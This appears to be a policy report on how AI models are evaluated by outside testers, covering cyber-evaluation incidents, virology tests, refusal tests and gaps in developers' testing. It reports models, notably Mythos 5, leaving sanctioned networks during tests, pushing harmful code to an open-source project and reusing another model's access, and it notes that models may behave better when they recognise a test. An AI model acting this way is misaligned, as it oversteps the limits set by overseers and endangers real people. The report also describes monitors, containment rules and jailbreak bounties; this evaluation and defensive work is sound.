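UK AISI also had an incident that week. On 25 July it began evaluating seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

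According to OpenAI, UK AISI had named the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. It hadn't told the models what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it look as if the models couldn't complete the task without breaking the rules. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because models also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Out-Law reports that the institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors.

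| | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open, although Anthropic's prompt ruled it out | Open on purpose |
| Limits given to the model | None on where to search | Some networks and systems, but no rules for using the internet |
| Runs with incidents | 6 among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed | 10 of 122 |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, up to seven months later | UK AISI's security team, within three days |

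The two rates help explain why UK AISI found its problem sooner, but they don't show which evaluator was more careless, because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of cyber test and UK AISI's covers one difficult task. On that task, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

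UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to an open-source project, and the volunteer who maintained the project refused to accept it. Testing several companies' models in the same exercise created another problem, because Sol used access that another developer's model had left behind online.

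Divided responsibility can't fully explain these failures, because UK AISI controlled both the instructions and the environment. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### The models' part in the incidents

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. By September the company had changed its view, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

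Anthropic also built a simulation of a capture-the-flag task that was impossible to solve within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training made the newer models' reasoning less biased. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If the newer models were only better at recognizing the test, the lower rate would offer little assurance about how they would behave on a real network.

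An evaluator can't rely on an instruction in the prompt to contain a model, so someone has to close the connection or monitor how the model uses it.

### New rules for outside tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says it had since resumed them under new rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

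- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The evaluator confirms that the task is solvable and has the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.
- Every prompt sets out the permitted targets and actions, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
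- A monitor follows each run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the run if the model breaks the limits.

The third rule would have helped in both sets of incidents. In UK AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, ruling out internet use more explicitly prevented most malicious actions but not all, so the fourth rule is still needed.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that a task has a permitted solution. Irregular is reviewing more runs by hand and will recheck its fictional names before each run. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also cut off internet access for all its tests until it has a new way to contain models. This makes the tests safer, but Irregular considers controlled internet access critical to some realistic tests. Its precaution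 may therefore have made cyber tests less realistic for several developers at once.

Irregular also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular appears not to have published the paper by early December.

The US government moved faster, and on 16 October NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says they include strict lists of permitted network connections, outside review of controls and a plan for shutting models down. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices are written for organisations that train or test models and offer little to those that the models attack.

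When several developers share an evaluator, one faulty set-up can affect tests for more than one of them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts should let a client find out, months later, whether its tests used a set-up that turned out to be faulty. The evaluator would need to record the exact configuration of every run. Irregular already keeps similar records for FrontierCyber, where it ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the challenges, system versions and settings, according to Help Net Security. If Irregular kept such records for all its tests, it could identify every affected client as soon as one of them reported a fault.

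### METR as the shared reviewer

Anthropic and UK AISI both asked METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks and lets it look beyond the dates of the known incidents. The arrangement was useful before the review began, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing the files. METR's November report on Anthropic's research was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR appears not to have published its findings on the incidents by early December.

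METR's role in the review could have been a problem if METR had made the same mistake in its own tests. In August, it said an initial scan had found no evidence of models attacking outsiders during its evaluations.

METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that the thieves used about $600,000 of credit, and that METR had accidentally left some unpublished evaluation data exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and METR's access is growing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October, six METR staff had office space and internal access at Anthropic.

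### One virology test for several developers

A specialist's mistakes can also affect several developers when they use the same test, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. But a common test lets outsiders compare models from different companies, at least roughly.

The drawback is that any gap in the test affects every developer that uses it. If the test doesn't cover getting past DNA suppliers' screening, for example, low scores from three developers' models wouldn't show whether those models could do it.

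SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data. If its test covers the same topics, a low score may show only that the filter worked on those topics. The model could still know about a danger that SecureBio left out of both the lists and the test.

Leaked questions would be another shared problem. If the questions and answers entered public training data, later models from every company could score higher without knowing more virology. This error is on the cautious side for a test of dangerous abilities, because it makes models look more capable than they are. But developers might then dismiss a real increase as an effect of the leak, and they would all lose the same measure of progress.

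### What hidden questions can catch

SecureBio's private questions can help detect a leak, because a model that has seen the shared questions should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones. SecureBio also puts unique marker text in its tests and searches public material for leaked tasks. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

How small a leak the hidden questions can reveal depends on how many there are. Suppose a test has 250 shared questions and 50 hidden ones of equal difficulty, and a model would normally get 60% of either set right. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is about

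√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 250 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance. If a third of the shared questions leaked and the model then answered all of those correctly, its shared score would rise by about 13 points. SecureBio could miss a leak of that size in a single comparison. More hidden questions would help, as would checking whether older models had shown the same gap.

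Hidden questions don't fix blind spots if the same people write both sets. Hiding questions also makes it harder for outsiders to find bad ones. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that organisations with private tests can have financial conflicts of interest and can introduce bias even when acting in good faith. A second group of virologists could address part of this concern by reviewing SecureBio's hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement.

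*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the questions private and share the results. It compares this with Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Each model would then take tests written by more people. But if one organisation ran all the tests, a fault like the one at Irregular could affect every one of them.

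### Would more specialists be safer?

When developers share an evaluator, one mistake can affect all of them, but the average number affected doesn't necessarily rise. Suppose any evaluator has a 5% chance of making a serious set-up error in a given year. If four developers share one, there is a 5% chance that an error affects all four. If each has its own, the chance that at least one is affected rises to about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19), but all four would almost never be affected in the same year. The average is 0.2 affected developers a year in both cases.

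A shared specialist may also make fewer errors, because it sees more models and learns from every client. New evaluators would have to gain that experience and could repeat mistakes that Irregular has already fixed. But when four developers share a faulty test, none of them has a sound result that might reveal the fault.

Relying on a few organisations also makes it more serious if one loses access to models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal to submit a model in a month. Access seems to have resumed at least partly by November, when UK AISI was among the testers of Mythos 5.2. If it hadn't, few other organisations could have replaced the institute's combination of cyber and alignment testing.

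Developers don't need a second specialist firm like Irregular to catch the kind of error that happened in 2026. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet doesn't take the rare skill needed to design a realistic cyber attack. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this to Semafor as a matter of "basic control measures". A developer's own engineers could repeat the check before every outside test. Blind spots in a virology test are harder to find because the reviewer has to know virology, so money for additional specialists would probably do more good there.

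## Which risks fall between the evaluators?

A second virology team could find gaps in the first team's tests, but it wouldn't help with a danger that nobody tests for. Some dangers need skills from two fields, so no single specialist covers them. Others are hard to judge because one test measures what a model can do and another measures what it refuses to do. Even when all the tests exist, readers often can't see how a developer used the results to reach a decision.

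### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has three dangerous abilities, one in each of three domains, and that *h* hours of testing in a domain miss its ability with probability

*e*^(−*h*/*T*)

where a smaller *T* means a faster tester. A generalist has *T* = 40. A specialist works twice as fast, so *T* = 20. The developer can pay for 120 hours in total.

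| Arrangement | Hours in each domain | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist in all three | 40, 40, 40 | 1.10 | 25% |
| Specialists in two, nobody in the third | 60, 60, 0 | 1.10 | 0% |
| Specialists in two, generalist in the third | 40, 40, 40 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Specialists in all three | 40, 40, 40 | 0.41 | 65% |

The generalist misses 3 × *e*^(−1) ≈ 1.10 abilities on average. The two specialists miss only about 0.10 in the domains they test, but they always miss the ability in the third, so their average is also 1.10 and the developer gains nothing from their expertise by this measure. Spreading specialists across all three domains lowers the average to 3 × *e*^(−2) ≈ 0.41.

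Having a generalist test the third domain achieves much of that improvement. The best argument for a broad screen is that even a fairly weak test is far better than none.

The example assumes that the model has a hidden ability in every domain, that all three abilities are equally harmful, that an hour of testing costs the same in each domain, and that each hour is as likely as the last to reveal an ability not yet found. Different assumptions could change the ranking. If there were only a 50% chance of a hidden ability in the third domain, the generalist would miss 0.92 abilities on average and the two specialists together would miss 0.60, so skipping that domain would be the better choice. A developer that skips a domain is therefore assuming that it is less dangerous, which may be reasonable if there is evidence for it.

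Poor access could also cancel out the specialists' advantage. If refusals halved their speed, specialists in all three domains would miss 1.10 abilities on average, the same as the generalist. If the model had a fourth ability that appeared only when someone combined two domains, and nobody tested that combination, the specialists would miss an average of 1.41 abilities instead of 0.41.

### AI agents that operate biological tools

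General AI agents that use biological tools are a real example of such a combination. These tools are AI programs built for biology, such as models that design proteins or predict the effects of a genetic change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that testing each alone doesn't reveal.

Using an advanced biological tool takes expertise. The user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, write scripts, interpret the output and often pass it on to another tool. An agent that can do these jobs lets people use tools they couldn't use before, even if it adds no new biological knowledge. For an expert, an agent could run many tools together and search more designs than a person could.

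The Forum also describes how an agent could weaken the tools' own protections. Some makers restrict who can use a tool or remove dangerous data from its training set. An agent might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or retrain one to restore what its makers removed. The Forum cites work by the research organisation RAND that found agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. Another RAND study suggests that barriers built into individual tools won't be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

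Testers already cover part of this combination. SecureBio tests whether models can use biological tools to design proteins and whether they can rebuild such tools from papers. UK AISI has also studied whether models can rebuild them. But each tester has to choose a small set of tools, and a new tool could appear a month after the model's release. Testing every combination is also impractical. With five models and 20 tools, there are 100 combinations of one model with one tool and 950 of one model with two tools.

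Testers can cut those numbers by concentrating on the tools that matter most for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum is mainly concerned with tools that help people design, modify or optimise something biological, and much less with defensive or analytical ones. But someone still has to decide which tools to include and when to repeat the test. The Forum says some developers may be well placed to assess these interactions, although they can't monitor every biological tool. It concludes that "no single entity" can manage the risks alone and asks developers, tool makers, governments and researchers to coordinate, but it doesn't say who should run the tests if they don't.

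It is even less clear who should test for risks that combine biology and cyber attack. Breaking into a restricted biological tool or an automated laboratory takes computer security skills, and judging what an attacker could do with that access takes a biologist. The results that Irregular and SecureBio published for GPT-6 Astra don't describe a test that required both skills. UK AISI's supply-chain test covered more than one field, but not biology.

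Safeguards designed for one field could also miss a combined attack. A filter that checks each message for dangerous biology may not flag an agent moving files and running a script. The Forum therefore recommends that developers monitor agents differently from chatbots, looking for warning signs across tool use, code, data access and long sequences of steps.

The Forum calls its account preliminary and bases it largely on conversations with experts. It gives no measurement showing that an agent and a tool are more dangerous together than their separate results would suggest. Protections outside the model may also reduce the risk. For example, tests found that upgraded DNA screening could detect some dangerous sequences that AI had rewritten or split up. The brief makes a good case for testing combinations, but developers can't use it to estimate how much risk they miss without those tests.

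### Testing ability and safeguards separately

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk remains with all the safeguards in place. That risk depends on what the model can do, how often an attacker can get past the safeguards, and how useful the model's answers are when that happens.

SecureBio considers both a model's ability and its safeguards part of an independent assessment. It didn't systematically try to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so it could measure only the model's ability with much confidence.

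SecureBio ran BioTIER, its refusal test of 542 prompts written by experts. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, but only the GPT-5.4 result included the automatic filters, so the comparison isn't fair.

BioTIER also includes questions that a model should answer, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the models with the best refusal scores tend to answer fewer of the permitted questions. Most of their mistaken refusals concern topics close to the dangerous ones, so SecureBio thinks developers could reduce them by defining the boundary better.

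By contrast, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. SecureBio had separately found that the model's helpful-only version set a record for evading DNA screening.

A refusal rate across a set of prompts doesn't give an attacker's chance of success, so these results together don't show that an attacker would fail about two times in three. If every attempt had an independent 34% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who needed only one answer would get it within ten attempts 98% of the time (1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). If the attacker needed ten different answers and had one attempt at each, the chance of getting them all would be about 1 in 50,000 (0.34¹⁰ ≈ 0.00002). Real attempts also aren't independent, since Sol may always refuse some topics and always answer others.

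Multiplying an average ability result by an average safeguard result can also mislead, because the people who are good at using the model may also be good at getting around its refusals. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and gets past the safeguards 90% of the time, after which the model's help raises the chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points. The other nine each get past the safeguards 10% of the time, and the model's help then raises their chance by 1 point.

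| | Gets past the safeguards | Gain from the model's help | Average increase in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 90% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Other attackers | 10% | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Whole group, calculated person by person | | | 0.99 points |
| Whole group, using the two averages | 18% | 1.9 points | 0.34 points |

Multiplying the two averages would underestimate the added risk by almost two thirds. A better test would have the same people attack the released version and then measure how much its answers helped them with a realistic but harmless task. That would also show whether a trick that gets past a refusal makes the answers worse.

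OpenAI has much of the evidence needed to connect the two results. It tests its safeguards itself, and says that it also has outsiders attack them and then checks that new models resist the attacks that worked in earlier rounds. In OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but like a BioTIER score, the 91.5% doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed or what the attacker would gain.

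The public bounty for GPT-5.5 came closer to a combined test. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological risk questions. This rewarded persistence and required participants to obtain actual answers. But they had to keep their findings confidential, and five questions cover only a small part of what someone planning an attack would need.

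### Following the evidence to a decision

Researchers have also studied how much of a developer's reasoning a reader can follow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology. Two SecureBio researchers helped write it, and the team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

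STREAM asks for information in six categories:

- the danger that the test relates to, and the results that would suggest a model does or doesn't have the ability
- the number and type of questions, and how the testers graded the answers
- the model version, the safeguards in use and the elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and results under other conditions
- the performance of human experts or another suitable comparison
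- how the developer interpreted the results

The last category covers how the developer gets from evidence to a decision. It includes what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, whether the developer chose that result in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, then settled their differences with the third. They also invited the companies to challenge the assessments. The standard lists 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as the separate items for human and AI graders, is counted once.

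Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report came close to that total for any one test. The highest totals were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3's laboratory protocol test and 11 of 23 for Opus 4's set of biology tasks. Gemini's best was 5 of 19. No report met any of the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what result would have overturned the conclusion.

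These omissions can change how a reader sees a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which had one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran the harder multiple-answer version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a clear increase in ability that OpenAI's scores didn't show. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later.

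Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others. The virology comparison probably favors Gemini, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, the results look much more serious next to the experts' scores than they do as a modest improvement on the last Gemini model.

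All three reports are from spring 2025, and some reporting has improved since then, as OpenAI's numerical thresholds for Astra's biology tests show.

STREAM can't show whether a decision was right, because McCaslin and colleagues designed it to assess reporting. A poor test could score well if the developer described it fully. The first version also leaves out expert red teaming and human uplift studies, which Anthropic relied on heavily in 2026. Each test is scored separately, so perfect scores wouldn't show that the developer had tested for every danger.

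### What nine developers cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows which risks each developer reported testing in its main model at the time.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation | Outside testers named |
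|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | UK AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, US CAISI, UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, Deloitte and others |
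| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | None |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No | No | No | No | No | None |

"No" means the institute found no published risk assessment, so a company may have run tests and kept them private. For xAI, "partly" refers to tests of deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. xAI has since named LatchBio as an outside evaluator whose work complements its own tests.

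The largest gap is between developers rather than specialists. The institute found no published assessment of any of these risks for four of the nine companies. An attacker can choose among models, so thorough tests of GPT-5.5 offer little protection if a similarly capable model hasn't been tested. The gap matters less the further those four companies' models trail the leading ones.

Having many outside testers doesn't guarantee that every risk gets tested either. OpenAI had at least five but reported no test of manipulation. Anthropic had only one, and the company tested manipulation itself by giving a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 two scenarios, one about discouraging people from voting and the other about deepening political division. Google DeepMind measured whether its model could change people's beliefs. OpenAI could have seen from these tests that its own programme had a gap, although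 it may have judged the risk less severe.

Other gaps are hard to see from the table's headings. A "yes" under biology and chemistry is weak evidence of chemistry testing, which developers do far less. The table also has no column for agents combined with biological tools or for attacks that use both biology and hacking. One reviewer on the institute's expert panel criticised developers for defining dangerous abilities too narrowly and not discussing how they chose the risks to test. Because the table is organised around the developers' categories, it is likely to miss dangers that none of them chose to test.

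Outside testing can also leave a gap if it finishes after a developer's staff start using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its staff were already using it. Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before wide internal use. If a model could act against its developer's wishes or help an employee cause harm, a test that finishes just before public release comes too late to prevent this during internal use.

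The institute also found no human uplift trial on any of the nine models. Panoplia Laboratories had run a randomised laboratory trial with novices, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, but it used older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers therefore had to use other kinds of test to estimate how much the newer models would help people.

Some gaps have closed, though they can reopen. In its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded no chemical risk testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost no detail about Meta's tests of Llama 4. By June, two chemistry experts had assessed Opus 4.7 and Meta had published a long report on Muse Spark. A month later, however, Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red teaming on Claude Opus 5.

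### Do developers' own teams join the results?

Developers can reply that outside specialists were never meant to cover everything. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal process but don't replace it. Internal teams know their systems best and can combine results that no single specialist receives.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, shows how this can work. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry and checked that its cyber ability was no greater than GPT-5.5's. It didn't repeat the AI research tests because the additional training data had nothing to do with that field. Its Safety Advisory Group then reviewed and approved the safeguards. This approach sensibly avoided unnecessary work, and a biology specialist couldn't have made the decision alone.

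The reply is strongest on ability and safeguards. OpenAI can compare a helpful-only model with the released one, read the results of jailbreak tests and monitor suspicious accounts. It says its safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models "sufficiently minimize" the risks. That could be true despite a BioTIER score of 66%, because monitoring and account bans could stop an attacker even when the model answers them. But outsiders can't confirm it without knowing how well the monitoring and bans work.

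Internal teams are less certain to catch dangers that cross fields. OpenAI's framework rates each risk category separately. A model just below High in two categories could be more dangerous in combination than either rating suggests, but the separate thresholds would not require stronger safeguards. This matters more for weaker models, which developers may release with fewer restrictions, than for Astra, which is already High in biology and Critical in cyber.

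The people who combine the results also work for a company that wants to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute's reviewers also found that several developers had made some of their commitments conditional on what competitors do. So even if a safety team combines the evidence correctly, the company could still decide on other grounds.

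An outside reviewer could check the whole argument through what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review. The reviewer follows the reasoning from the test results to the release decision and looks for weak steps. One weak step is treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, as a developer would if it assumed that an untested field was harmless.

METR has scrutinized Anthropic's claims about automated research in this way, but dangerous-capability tests still rarely get such scrutiny. As of June, the institute had found no independent review of the safety evaluations for any of the nine models.

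An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor will receive unredacted documents and report whether the company substantially complied with its duties under the law, including those concerning its safety framework. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit should reveal whether a developer skipped a test that its framework required, but it may not reveal a danger that the framework never mentioned.
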